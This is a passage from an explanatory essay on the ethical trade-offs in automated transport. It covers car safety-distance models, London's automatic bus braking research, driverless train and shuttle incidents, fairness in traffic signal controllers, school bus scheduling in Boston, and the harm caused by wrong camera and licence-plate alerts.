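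The same distance also determines blame. Once the gap is shorter than this, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than b_f. If they collide, the car that broke its rule is responsible. They can't collide if both follow these rules, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this for motion along the lane, made with theorem-proving software. The proof assumes that the cars can brake as the model requires.

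RSS has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other, and it applies when the car goes round the van. Suppose the car passes at 5 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², while the oncoming car travels at 14 m/s and brakes at only 3 m/s², because it is in its proper lane. With the same response time and acceleration as before, they must stay at least 50.5 metres apart. If passing takes four seconds, they come 76 metres closer, so the car needs a gap of 126.5 metres before it pulls out.

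This tells engineers when crossing is safe, but not whether the car may cross a solid line. D'Amato and colleagues point out that RSS does not consider conflicts between the traffic code and avoiding harm. They also think its following distance is considerably longer than the law requires, and warn that too strict a distance might make a car reject a useful evasive manoeuvre. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and argues that this boundary depends on what a society accepts. If so, engineers need to consider what a society accepts, as well as how brakes perform, when they choose a braking rate.

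### Learning the rules from drivers

In all these designs, an engineer can look up the penalty for crossing the line, the line's rank or the assumed braking rate. A neural network that learns to drive from recordings of people has no separate setting for the line, just as EthicAR's network has no weight for equality. If the drivers in the recordings usually went round parked vans, the network will tend to do so too.

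Tesla uses a single network to turn camera images into steering. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads this work, says such cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. In one of his examples, a car must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post that reproduces his argument, quotes him as saying that human values are "incredibly difficult" to write in code and easier to learn from data.

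He is probably right that nobody could write a rule for every puddle. But recordings can also include unfair habits, like those of the Portland drivers who stopped less often for black pedestrians. Tesla makes part of the moral decision when it selects which recordings to use.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) explains that learned planners usually have no traffic rules in their training objective. They pick up the rules indirectly, or separate software filters out illegal paths afterwards. This filtering takes extra computing and can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

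*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a driving model on rules from Britain's Highway Code. After learning only from examples, the model followed the rule on safe speed every time in clear weather and on wet roads, but only 43.6% of the time on icy roads. Further training with rewards for obeying the rules raised compliance on ice to 100%. Some other behaviour improved by only about 2 to 4 percentage points.

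Rewarding a system for following one rule can also make it look worse on a benchmark. In *DriveZero* (2026), a reward for obeying traffic lights cut red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of the system's benchmark scores fell. The benchmark doesn't count red-light violations, so a developer who chose between the two versions by score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

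Other systems learn without human examples, by driving among copies of themselves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested one on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. In 128 scenarios where the car began in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes first in all but one. At pedestrian crossings it was less conventional, giving way in 71% of cases by driving over the crossing behind the pedestrian. This avoids a collision, but the pedestrian may find it alarming.

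### Robotaxis that wait less

A pedestrian in San Francisco had a similar experience with a Waymo robotaxi, which began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports this and other signs that the company's cars no longer drove as politely as they once had. Passengers and other drivers described cars changing lanes in a tunnel, passing close to other vehicles and going out of turn at a junction.

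Waymo had made the change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager there, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave an example almost identical to the van case. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so Waymo's cars now go round a stopped delivery truck as a human driver would.

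Gerdes and Thornton made much the same argument for treating lane markings as costs, and it is a good one when the other lane is clear. One passenger who used to avoid Waymos downtown now takes them there, although she sometimes finds them uncomfortably close to other cars. The software also has to recognise stopped vehicles it must not pass, such as a school bus letting children off.

Ludwick's defence covers rules that conflict, so it may not apply to everything the cars did. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. The officer did not mention a blocked lane or danger that would have justified the turn. Ludwick declined to comment on specific incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the software gave the rule too little weight or failed to recognise the sign.

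## What moral choices do automated buses and trains face?

When a bus or train brakes hard to avoid hitting someone, its standing passengers may fall. Buses and trains also face choices that cars rarely do, such as whether to close the doors before a late passenger can board or pull away before an elderly passenger has sat down.

### Braking for a pedestrian

Much of the evidence comes from London, where Transport for London wanted to know whether automatic emergency braking on buses would do more good than harm. The system monitors the road ahead and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't acted. In *The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard*, Knight, Dodd and colleagues (2022) describe research they completed in 2018.

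Police reports on 48 deaths showed why drivers need help. Thirty of the dead were pedestrians who crossed in front of a bus moving at normal traffic speed. In about two-thirds of cases, the bus hit the pedestrian less than a second after the danger became recognisable, and drivers normally take 0.75 to 1.5 seconds to react.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers reviewed each of 21 pedestrian deaths and 27 non-fatal pedestrian collisions, using police files and video from buses. They judged that the system could have prevented between 2 and 10 of the deaths, depending on how well it worked, and between 13 and 24 of the other collisions. They then applied these shares to London's collision records and estimated that the system might prevent two or three of the roughly 11 pedestrian deaths involving buses each year, or up to about 25%.

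The harm to passengers has two sources. The first is that in a real emergency, the system often brakes harder than the driver would have. Drivers in the recorded pedestrian collisions slowed the bus by 2.9 m/s² on average, which would injure an estimated 0.7% of the people on board. The system would brake at 3.0 to 5.5 m/s² and injure an estimated 1.0 to 1.8%. With 19 passengers, the London average, that means one extra injury, usually slight, in every 5 to 17 emergencies.

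The other source of injuries is false activations, when the bus brakes for no reason and any resulting injury would not otherwise have happened. Nobody knew how often a production system would do this, so Knight and colleagues assumed one false activation per 600,000 to 1,000,000 km of bus travel, or 490 to 817 a year across London's fleet.

The researchers also needed the number of injuries per false activation. Operators recorded 974 injuries a year from braking without a collision, and video showed how these were spread across gentle and hard stops. The researchers divided the injuries at each level of braking by the number of stops at that level. But they had measured stops on only 400 km of driving, in which no bus braked harder than 3.5 m/s², so they had to extrapolate the number of harder stops. They estimated about 25 stops a year at 8 to 9 m/s², close to the hardest a bus can brake,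 with an average of 1.26 injuries per stop. At 6 to 7 m/s², the average was 0.12.

The researchers concluded that almost all the added danger came from false activations. Full braking would prevent the most deaths, provided that each bus had fewer than one false activation per 600,000 km. Systems that limited braking to 5 or 7 m/s² did better when the researchers converted all injuries into money, using government values that put a slight injury at less than 1% of a death. Transport for London's specification allowed full braking because the agency aimed to eliminate deaths, and a limit would guarantee that the system prevented fewer of them. The specification also adopted the 600,000 km figure as a provisional standard.

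### How many false activations are too many?

The trade-off fits in one line. Automatic braking helps on balance as long as:

false activations ÷ true activations < harm prevented per true activation ÷ harm caused per false activation

Suppose that each true activation prevents one casualty, after subtracting any passengers it injures. That number is invented, but the harm per false activation comes from the London research. At 6 to 7 m/s², the harm is 0.12 casualties, so it would cancel the benefit at about eight false activations for each true one (1 ÷ 0.12). At 8 to 9 m/s², the harm is 1.26 casualties and the limit falls to 0.8 false activations for each true one (1 ÷ 1.26), so more than half of all activations would have to be true.

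The figure of 1.26 depended on the extrapolation from 400 km of driving. Dodd, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Safety Standard*, replaced that extrapolation with data from 50 buses that travelled more than 1.1 million km in service. Hard braking was far more common than the first study had assumed. After adjustment for empty buses, stops at 8 to 9 m/s² occurred about once every 245,000 km instead of once every 19 million km.

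At that rate, London's buses would make about 2,000 such stops a year, though Dodd and colleagues give 80, which doesn't match their own rate. The number of injured passengers had not changed, so each hard stop must injure far fewer people than the first study estimated. Spreading the same 31 or so injuries over 2,000 stops gives about 0.016 per stop, and roughly 60 false activations for each true one would then be acceptable.

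The table shows the researchers' own estimates of casualties prevented each year, after subtracting those the system causes. They corrected a small error in the first study before comparing the two.

| Hardest automatic braking | With the first study's data | With the later data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 57 to 117 | 55 to 117 |
| 7 m/s² | 67 to 111 | 90 to 123 |
| 9 m/s² | −69 to 41 | 102 to 142 |

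With the later data, full braking also prevented the most deaths and had the highest monetary value. The evidence is much better than before, but the 50 buses recorded only 36 of the hardest stops. The allowance for empty buses came from video of 60 heavy braking events, 10 of them with passengers on board. Separate data from almost a billion kilometres of bus travel showed a similar frequency of heavy braking, which makes a large error less likely.

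Engineers might also try to protect passengers by making the brakes apply more gradually. In laboratory tests, people standing without support could only just keep their balance at about 0.5 m/s², and sudden changes made it harder. In one emergency stop that Dodd and colleagues recorded, the driver reached full braking in half a second. At the rate of change common in laboratory tests, this would have taken 1.25 seconds. A bus travelling at 25 mph would then need almost 4 metres more to stop, which could easily be enough to hit the pedestrian. The researchers could not establish how much more gradual braking would help passengers, because the video systems recorded braking too coarsely.

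### Who gains and who loses

A total can hide a transfer of harm from one group to another, as it did with the Munich planner. Dodd and colleagues found that bus passengers as a group would be slightly worse off even if the system never made a mistake. They gain when the bus avoids hitting another vehicle, but the harm from harder braking in pedestrian emergencies slightly outweighs that gain. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the bus.

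Injured passengers and pedestrians differ in age and sex. Women made up 74% of the adult and elderly passengers hurt in the recorded braking incidents, while men made up about half of the pedestrians hurt by buses. Transport for London had worried that the system might protect younger, fitter people at the expense of older ones, so the researchers added up its effects on passengers, pedestrians and others for each age group and sex. Every group had fewer injuries overall with the system if false activations were rarer than one per 300,000 km. At one per 200,000 km, elderly women had more injuries overall than without it.

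This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't compensate the individual. An elderly woman who breaks her wrist on a bus gains nothing from another reaching the pavement safely. A better justification is that nearly all bus passengers are also pedestrians, usually at both ends of the same trip. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a passenger or a pedestrian in an emergency has good reason to accept a small chance of a fall in exchange for a lower chance of being run over.

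Lawlor's rule against endangering people who are where they are entitled to be does not seem to forbid hard braking that puts bus passengers at risk. He objects to imposing a risk of death as high as 1%, and braking very rarely kills anyone on a bus. Passengers also accept that a human driver will brake as hard as possible for a child, and the automatic system can't brake any harder.

### The last distance at which a bus can act

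A bus that acts earlier to avoid a pedestrian can brake more gently. *Evaluating Safety Envelopes for Bus-VRU Interactions* (Elawad, Murgovski and Kovaceva, 2026) presents a method, developed at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, for calculating how long an automated bus can wait before acting. For a given speed and position on the road, software searches combinations of braking and steering for the shortest distance from which the bus can still miss the pedestrian. The bus must stay in its lane and keep within limits on how much danger the pedestrian and the standing passengers would perceive.

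The passengers' limit uses a formula for the share of standing passengers who find the ride uncomfortable:

share = (1 − e^(−3.88a − 0.91j)) ÷ (1 + e^(7.85 − 3.88a − 0.91j))

Here a is the strength of the acceleration or braking in m/s², and j is how quickly it changes, in m/s³. When braking is steady, j is zero and the share is 2% at 1 m/s², 48% at 2 m/s² and 98% at 3 m/s².

Elawad and colleagues compared a 75% limit on passengers' discomfort with a 100% limit, which in effect ignores it. In one example, a bus travelling at 50 km/h under the 75% limit needs 53.7 metres to stop in front of a pedestrian, but only 21.9 metres to steer past and stop beyond them. Under the 100% limit, steering past takes 17.5 metres. The method locates the bus by its rear axle, so these distances seem to include several metres of the bus itself.

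They checked the method against 43 real crashes in which a bus hit a pedestrian. By their count, all but one of the drivers had braked too late for even an ideal manoeuvre to succeed. This is a weak test because 27 of the drivers had not braked at all, and a distance of zero would count as too short under any method.

Discomfort is also a poor measure of danger. At 2.9 m/s², the formula predicts that about 97% of standing passengers will be uncomfortable, whereas Knight and colleagues estimated that such braking injures 0.7% of everyone on board. A designer who uses the 75% limit will make the bus brake many metres earlier, mostly to spare passengers discomfort. A collision is harder to predict at that distance, so the bus will also brake for more people who were never going to step out.

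### What London requires

London was the first city to require automatic emergency braking on buses, according to the National Road Safety Conference's *Bus Safety Standard*. The rule applies to new buses entering service from 2024. Dodd and colleagues reviewed the specification and found that it set strict limits on false activations but required little braking. A system could pass if it slowed the bus slightly in the easiest test, was switched on by default and did not brake for someone at a bus stop. They warned that relaxing the limit on false activations without requiring better braking could lead to cheap systems that saved few people.

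Transport for London's *Bus Safety Standard 2* (2026) extends the requirement to collisions at the side of the bus and during turns, but only for new buses from 2033, and preferably from 2030. The authority chose the later date because it expects several manufacturers to offer the technology by then. A second system, due on the same dates, will detect people in front of a stationary bus and either warn the driver or prevent the bus from pulling away. A false activation of this system delays the bus by a few seconds but does not throw passengers to the floor, so engineers can make it much more sensitive under the formula above.

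*Bus Safety Standard* (Halford, 2026) reports that casualties fell by 40.8% between 2016/17 and 2023/24 on routes whose buses met the London standard, compared with 21.5% on other routes. The standard includes many other measures, such as cameras in place of mirrors, and automatic braking became compulsory only in 2024. The figures therefore provide little evidence of whether the braking works as well as the researchers predicted.

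### Why a train has fewer choices

Dodd and colleagues cite research suggesting that trains with standing passengers should brake at no more than 1.1 to 1.5 m/s². At 1.3 m/s², a train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 190 metres to stop, compared with 27 metres for a bus braking at 9 m/s². The train can't steer either, so if someone falls onto the track 100 metres ahead, it will hit them whatever its software does. The decisions that matter come earlier, when engineers choose how to keep people off the track and when the system determines whether a train may leave a station.

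Metro designers can remove many of these choices. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people and vehicles off the line. Platform doors, which open only when a train is standing behind them, prevent passengers from falling or jumping in front of it. The software then does not need to distinguish a person from a plastic bag on the track.

Platform doors are expensive, and some driverless metros do without them. Nuremberg and Vancouver use sensors that detect when someone enters the track at a station, and the system then stops approaching trains. This brings back the problem of false activations, since a sensor that reliably detects a child may also react to a large bag. A false activation mainly causes delay, unless a train stops in a tunnel and frightened passengers try to get out.

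On an open railway, people also use level crossings, walk beside the track and trespass on it. At 160 km/h the same braking takes about 760 metres, so a detector would have to distinguish someone on the rails from someone standing safely beside them at that distance. A train that braked for everyone near the line would rarely keep to its timetable, but one that braked only after the detector had confirmed someone was on the rails would usually still hit them, though at a lower speed.

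Objects can block even a line that is closed to other traffic. In May 2023, part of a crane fell from a building site onto the elevated track of the driverless metro in Taichung, Taiwan, close to a station. A train left the station and hit it, killing one passenger and injuring others. Train control systems track other trains, but many cannot detect a fallen object. A driver might have seen the crane and stayed at the platform. Without a driver, the operator has to provide another safeguard, such as obstacle sensors or staff who can stop trains immediately.

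### Doors, alarms and evacuation

Door sensors involve a similar trade-off. If they react to the slightest resistance, one bag can delay a full train. If they are less sensitive, they may miss a trapped coat or thin strap, and the train may drag the passenger along the platform. Dragging a passenger is so much worse than a delay that designers should accept many needless reopenings to prevent one such accident.

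Designers also have to decide what a train does when a passenger pulls the alarm. Many metro trains continue to the next station, where staff and ambulance crews can reach passengers more easily than in a tunnel. This is usually best when someone has collapsed, and often when there is a fire. But it would be terrible for a person caught in the doors, so the train needs to stop if the alarm is pulled while it is still leaving the platform.

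Evacuation is harder without staff on board. In July 2014, two failures stranded passengers on Vancouver's driverless trains, and some forced the doors open and walked along the track. Keeping the doors locked protects people from moving trains and electrified rails, but leaves them in a hot or smoky carriage. Staff usually make this decision from a control room, using cameras and intercoms, so passengers who can't hear announcements or use an intercom may be unable to tell them what is wrong.

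### Shuttles and driverless buses

Early trials of automated shuttles used small vehicles at low speed, usually with an attendant on board. In July 2019 a pedestrian in Vienna walked into the side of a shuttle and suffered minor injuries, and the city's transport company suspended the trial. Witnesses said she was wearing headphones and looking at her phone. Better braking would probably have made little difference, because slowing down doesn't prevent someone from walking into the side of a vehicle.

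In August 2021, during the Tokyo Paralympics, a Toyota shuttle in the athletes' village hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a pedestrian crossing, and his injuries forced him to miss his event. According to Toyota, the shuttle had stopped at a junction and the operator on board had started it again. Its sensors detected him and it braked, but it didn't stop in time. Automated vehicles are often designed and operated on the assumption that pedestrians will notice a slow vehicle and wait. That assumption puts blind people at greater risk, and it was especially unsafe in a village housing Paralympic athletes.

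Larger automated buses have mostly kept their staff. A Scottish service that ran between Fife and Edinburgh from 2023 to 2025 had a safety driver at the wheel and a second employee to help passengers. Fusion Processing supplied the automated driving system, and its chief executive told Halford that buses could run without safety drivers by the end of 2027 if the law allows it. Kerri Cheek, who manages bus safety development at Transport for London, expects London to be among the last places to adopt such buses because its streets are busy and complex.

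### Travelling without staff

Besides driving, a bus driver lowers the ramp for a wheelchair, asks people to clear the space for it, tells a blind passenger which stop this is and waits until someone with a walking stick has sat down. Transport for London notes that older people and children are more likely to be injured on a bus, and that even a slight injury can make a vulnerable person less willing to travel by bus again.

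When a bus has no driver, software or remote staff must decide how long it waits at a stop, and a formula that minimises total delay can treat disabled passengers badly. Suppose a wheelchair user needs an extra 30 seconds to board and the next bus comes in 15 minutes. The bus would wait if it had 20 people on board, because their combined delay would be only 10 minutes, but it would leave if it had 40, because their combined delay would be 20 minutes. The wheelchair user would be left behind whenever the bus was busy, including most mornings on the way to work.

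Operators could program an automated bus to always wait for anyone who needs the ramp, provided that the wheelchair space is free. If a pram is in the space, someone still has to persuade its owner to fold it, and a recorded announcement may fail to do this. The ramp can also jam, leaving a passenger unable to get off.

Railways can solve part of the problem by building platforms level with the train floor, so that nobody needs a ramp. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, but each train carries a member of staff who can work the doors and help passengers. Removing that person would save money on every journey, but it would mainly hurt the passengers who need help.

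## What moral choices are built into signals, timetables and street cameras?

A bus that waits half a minute for a wheelchair user delays everyone else on board. Traffic signals also trade one person's time for another's every time the lights change, and a school timetable does so for a whole year. Cameras that pick out vehicles or passengers can bring the police to someone who has done nothing wrong.

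### How a signal chooses who waits

The simplest signals change at fixed times, whatever the traffic. An adaptive controller detects approaching vehicles with wire loops under the road, cameras or radar, and estimates the queue in each lane. It then compares the available phases, which are sets of movements that can safely have a green light together. For each phase, it predicts the delay to everyone else, scores that delay with a cost function and picks the phase with the lowest score. It repeats the calculation every few seconds. Engineers also set a minimum green time, so that people can get across, and often a maximum.

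The cost function can count vehicles or people. Suppose 12 cars carrying 18 people are waiting on one road. A bus carrying 40 people is waiting on the other, along with 10 pedestrians who could cross during the same phase. The controller has to hold one group for 20 seconds.

| What the formula counts | Cost of holding the cars | Cost of holding the bus and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 12 × 20 = 240 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
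| People | 18 × 20 = 360 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |

A controller that counts vehicles holds the bus, and one that counts people holds the cars.

The city's equipment may determine who is counted before anyone discusses fairness. A wire loop detects metal, so it counts a full bus as one vehicle and misses pedestrians. A push button registers that somebody wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting.

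*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the number of delayed people. People in vehicles count as delayed when their vehicle is moving at less than 5 km/h, and pedestrians count as delayed while they wait at a crossing. Each second of delay has the same weight, whether it is a person's first or hundredth.

This can be hard on people who travel alone. Suppose that one pedestrian wants to cross a road where another 18 people arrive in cars every 20 seconds. Holding the pedestrian for 20 more seconds always costs 20 person-seconds, and holding the cars costs 360, so the controller never stops the cars. Engineers can prevent this by squaring each person's total wait. Holding the cars then costs 18 × 20² = 7,200. If the pedestrian has already waited w seconds, another 20 seconds costs:

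(w + 20)² − w² = 40w + 400

This exceeds 7,200 once the pedestrian has waited 170 seconds. If the engineers cube the waits instead, the lights change after about 39 seconds. The choice of exponent therefore determines how long one person must wait for the convenience of many.

The controller in *DeCoR* (2026) uses a related method. It gives each crossing a score, where lower is better, that combines the worst individual delay with the total demand, separately for vehicles and pedestrians, and adds steep penalties for extreme waits. The combined score for several crossings is the square root of the sum of their squared scores. Two crossings with scores of 10 and 0 therefore get a combined score of 10, while two with scores of 5 each get about 7, which discourages letting one crossing become much worse than the others.

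Better control can also reduce the conflict between drivers and pedestrians. In the simulations of *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pedestrians waited an average of 2.1 seconds with a learned controller and 5.9 seconds with fixed signals. Crossings without signals had the same 2.1-second wait, but right-of-way conflicts with vehicles rose from 1.8 in light traffic to 28.1 in the heaviest. The learned controller changed the lights 284 times, and the fixed signals changed 54 times. A low average can still include a few long waits, and such frequent changes could leave slow walkers in the road unless engineers set a generous minimum crossing time.

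### Fair to whom?

*FairSCOSCA* (2026) describes fairness as important but largely overlooked in traffic control. The earlier studies it reviews use different measures of fairness, including the spread of delay, queue length and variation in waiting times. Low variation is a poor goal by itself because it can favour making everyone worse off, as the equality term in the Munich planner can.

Ramp metering shows why a city might still want some measure of equality. Signals on a motorway's slip roads release cars a few at a time to keep motorway traffic moving. A driver who joins at a busy junction may lose several minutes every morning for the benefit of people who live further out. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026) reviews methods that limit this inequality, some of which penalise a ramp's delay more heavily as the wait grows.

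It also warns that learned controllers need a lot of data, are hard to interpret and are not yet transparent or reliable enough for safety-critical traffic control. *FairSCOSCA* avoids these problems by adding fairness to SCOOT and SCATS, two established adaptive systems, instead of training a new one. This seems more practical for a city that has to explain long red lights to residents.

### Making way for ambulances

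Almost everyone agrees that an ambulance should go first, so the remaining choice is how early to stop the other traffic. If the lights change just before the ambulance arrives, it may get stuck behind cars that haven't had time to move. If the lights change much earlier, people on the side roads wait at an empty junction.

Suppose 30 people are waiting on the side road, and changing the lights 40 seconds earlier saves the ambulance 15 seconds. The early change adds 1,200 person-seconds of delay, so a controller that weighted the patient's time like any other traveller's would not make it. Yet most people would gladly wait 40 seconds longer so that someone with a cardiac arrest could get help 15 seconds sooner. Adding up small delays until they outweigh a serious harm is a mistake here, and engineers normally avoid it by giving the ambulance priority and then looking for ways to reduce everyone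 else's delay.

*Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (2026) describes software that calculates when to change the lights at several junctions ahead of an emergency vehicle, using the vehicle's position, the state of the signals and data from traffic sensors. In simulation, it produced nearly the best possible travel times with little delay to crossing traffic. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) combines signal control with route choice, because an ambulance may get through sooner by avoiding a queue than by waiting for the lights to clear it.

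Learning by trial and error would be unacceptable with real patients, so *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) uses a decision transformer, a type of network that learns from recorded sequences of actions. None of these methods helps if the vehicles in front can't move, as when a power cut left robotaxis stalled in San Francisco.

### School hours in Boston

School buses are expensive, and a district needs fewer of them if its schools start at different times. Suppose three schools need 10 buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 10 buses may be able to serve all three, but some children have to be at school by 7:30.

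Boston Public Schools held a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Their software assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and allocates a bus to each route. According to the education news site The 74, it did in 30 minutes what had taken ten staff 3,000 hours. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the designers wrote with school officials, reports that the district cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017.

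The district also used the team's software to plan new school hours. The team's paper, *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), argues that districts usually set start times piecemeal, and that the results can be expensive, unfair and bad for pupils' health. It cites medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers. Boston wanted high schools to start later and younger children to get home before late afternoon, without spending more on buses.

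In December 2017, the district announced new hours for most of its schools. Many teenagers would have gained sleep, and the district would have saved money. But many younger children would have started much earlier, some before 7:30, and gone home in the early afternoon. A parent who worked until five would have needed several hours of childcare every day. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the new hours within weeks.

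In 2019 the news site K-12 Dive quoted Bertsimas on such opposition: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." He has a point, because the old hours also harmed children, but families had grown used to them. Parents elsewhere have raised similar objections to new start times, including the effects on after-school activities, transport and meals.

These objections have merit because the plan's benefits were spread across the district, while particular families would have had to change their jobs or pay for childcare. A greater overall benefit doesn't help those families unless the district shares the gains, for example by spending some of the savings on after-school care. Phasing in the new hours over several years would also have given parents time to adjust.

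The routing software stayed in use. After two years, The 74 reported nearly 400 fewer bus trips, leaving 2,800 trips and around 620 buses. The figures come from people with an interest in the project's success. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that a company Bertsimas started was in talks with almost 30 other districts. A smaller fleet is still easy to verify, but a bus budget can't show whether new school hours are fair.

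### Alerts at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested software that analysed live camera images at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. Staff and specialists chose 11 uses for the software from an initial list of 77, according to *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial. The software sent alerts to station supervisors, who decided how to respond.

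| What the software was set to detect | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| People entering closed areas | just over 7,000 |
| Someone over the yellow platform line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Someone on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and electric scooters | 644 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |

The remaining categories brought the total to over 44,000 alerts. Some of these came from tests in which staff acted out the behaviour, probably including all six weapon alerts, since nobody reported a real weapon.

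Some alerts were wrong. The software could not distinguish a folding bicycle from an ordinary one, or an electric scooter from a child's, so TfL switched off both alerts. The software also flagged parents for fare evasion when they went through the gates with their children. TfL corrected this by making it ignore anyone shorter than the gate. Other alerts were accurate but useless, such as those for every dropped newspaper or for train drivers walking past the end of the platform.

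TfL wanted to detect aggression but could not get the training data, so it chose to detect raised arms, a gesture that often goes with aggression. It added that threatened staff could also raise their arms to call for help. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* objected that people also raise their arms in frustration or to get someone's attention in a crowd. No violence against staff was reported during the trial, which produced 66 raised-arms alerts.

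Whether an alert helps or harms someone depends largely on who responds. TfL based its ten-minute limit for benches on behaviour that had preceded suicide attempts, and a kind word from staff could save a life. Passengers who had fallen set off the alert for people on the floor, but so did rough sleepers and beggars. Whoever responded could bring them a blanket or order them to leave.

The purpose of the trial also changed. At first the software blurred every face, and TfL kept images for only 14 days. After six months, TfL stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders and wanted to keep images of repeat offenders for longer. TfL relied on staff to recognise and report repeat offenders, but they sent in too few reports to build a single case. It didn't use facial recognition, which the EU AI Act restricts when police use it live in public places.

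By then, fare alerts had become too frequent for anyone to check, with more than 300 on some days. TfL considered them accurate and let the system mark them as acknowledged automatically, so the 26,000 alerts are not all confirmed cases of fare evasion. TfL later turned to a narrower use at Custom House, a station on the driverless Docklands Light Railway. Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms* reports that software there alerts the control centre to people or objects on the track.

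### Why accurate cameras produce wrong alerts

Most of a camera's alerts can be wrong even if it classifies almost every car correctly. Suppose a plate reader checks a million cars, and police are looking for 100 of them. The reader flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, or about 1,000 cars. Police then receive about 1,100 alerts, and about 91% of them are wrong.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how common the target is, or its base rate. In the table, only the base rate changes, while the error rate stays the same.

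| Share of people or cars that match the target | Correct alerts per million | Wrong alerts per million | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 950 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

This is why software may work quite well for fare evasion, which is common, but badly for weapons, which are rare. It is also why a human check matters so much. If an officer compares each flagged car with the description of the wanted one and catches 95% of the mistakes, the 1,000 wrong alerts fall to 50. A third of the remaining alerts are still wrong, so the officer should approach the driver as someone who may well be innocent.

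### The Gilliam family

On 2 August 2020, Brittney Gilliam was taking her six-year-old daughter, her 12-year-old sister and two teenage nieces to a nail salon in Aurora, Colorado. A plate reader at a junction had matched her car with a stolen vehicle. Police drew their guns and made the family get on the ground. They handcuffed Gilliam, her sister and the older niece, according to CBS News.

The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle in Montana with the same plate number as Gilliam's blue SUV. The radio station WCBE reported that the officers had not checked whether the SUV matched the stolen vehicle's description. Slevin (2024) writes in *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police* that the officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and removed the girls' handcuffs after about eight and a half minutes. Prosecutors found no evidence that the officers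 had committed a crime, partly because they had followed their training for stopping a stolen car, but called the incident "unacceptable and preventable". In 2024 the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

The camera may have read Gilliam's plate correctly. The mistake was to treat a matching plate number as a matching vehicle, even though the state and the type of vehicle were both different. Engineers could have made the system send an alert only when the number, state and vehicle type all matched. The officers' training was also at fault, because it taught them how to approach a stolen car but didn't require them to check whether the car was stolen.

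Later cases went wrong at other points. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a motoring journalist whose plate read 34 10 DTM. Somebody in California had reported a stolen plate, and it had been entered in the national database as 34 DTM, without the small "10". Better cameras wouldn't have prevented this error, because the database entry was wrong. In CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* (2026), Flock Safety, which makes the plate readers, responds that such cases are rare and that an alert should never be the only reason for a stop.

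Having officers check a licence plate reader's alerts protects people only if the officers act on what they find. In May 2024, a reader in North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, wrongly flagged an 18-year-old's Dodge Charger as a stolen Dodge Challenger. According to the Police Funding Database, the officers quickly recognised the mistake but still ordered her out of the car at gunpoint and handcuffed her. She received $250,000.

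### Looking up where a car has been

Police can also use plate readers to find out where somebody has been, even without an alert. In *A Defense Attorney Playbook For Challenging Flock Evidence*, Lerer (2026) puts the number of readers in the United States at close to 150,000, most of them made by Flock. A reader usually records every passing vehicle, so the database consists almost entirely of records about people whom nobody suspects. American courts disagreed in 2026 about whether police need a warrant to search it.

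In January, a federal court in Virginia upheld Norfolk's use of license plate cameras. It reasoned that photographs from 75 groups of cameras, kept for 21 days, did not "track" all of a person's movements. Flock Safety's announcement, *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026), says that more than 30 courts have found no breach of privacy in the use of fixed plate readers.

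In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that when police demand phone location records from a technology company, they carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The ruling didn't mention license plate readers, but *SCOTUS Ruling Could Be Bad News for Flock* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that civil rights lawyers expect defendants to apply the same reasoning to them.

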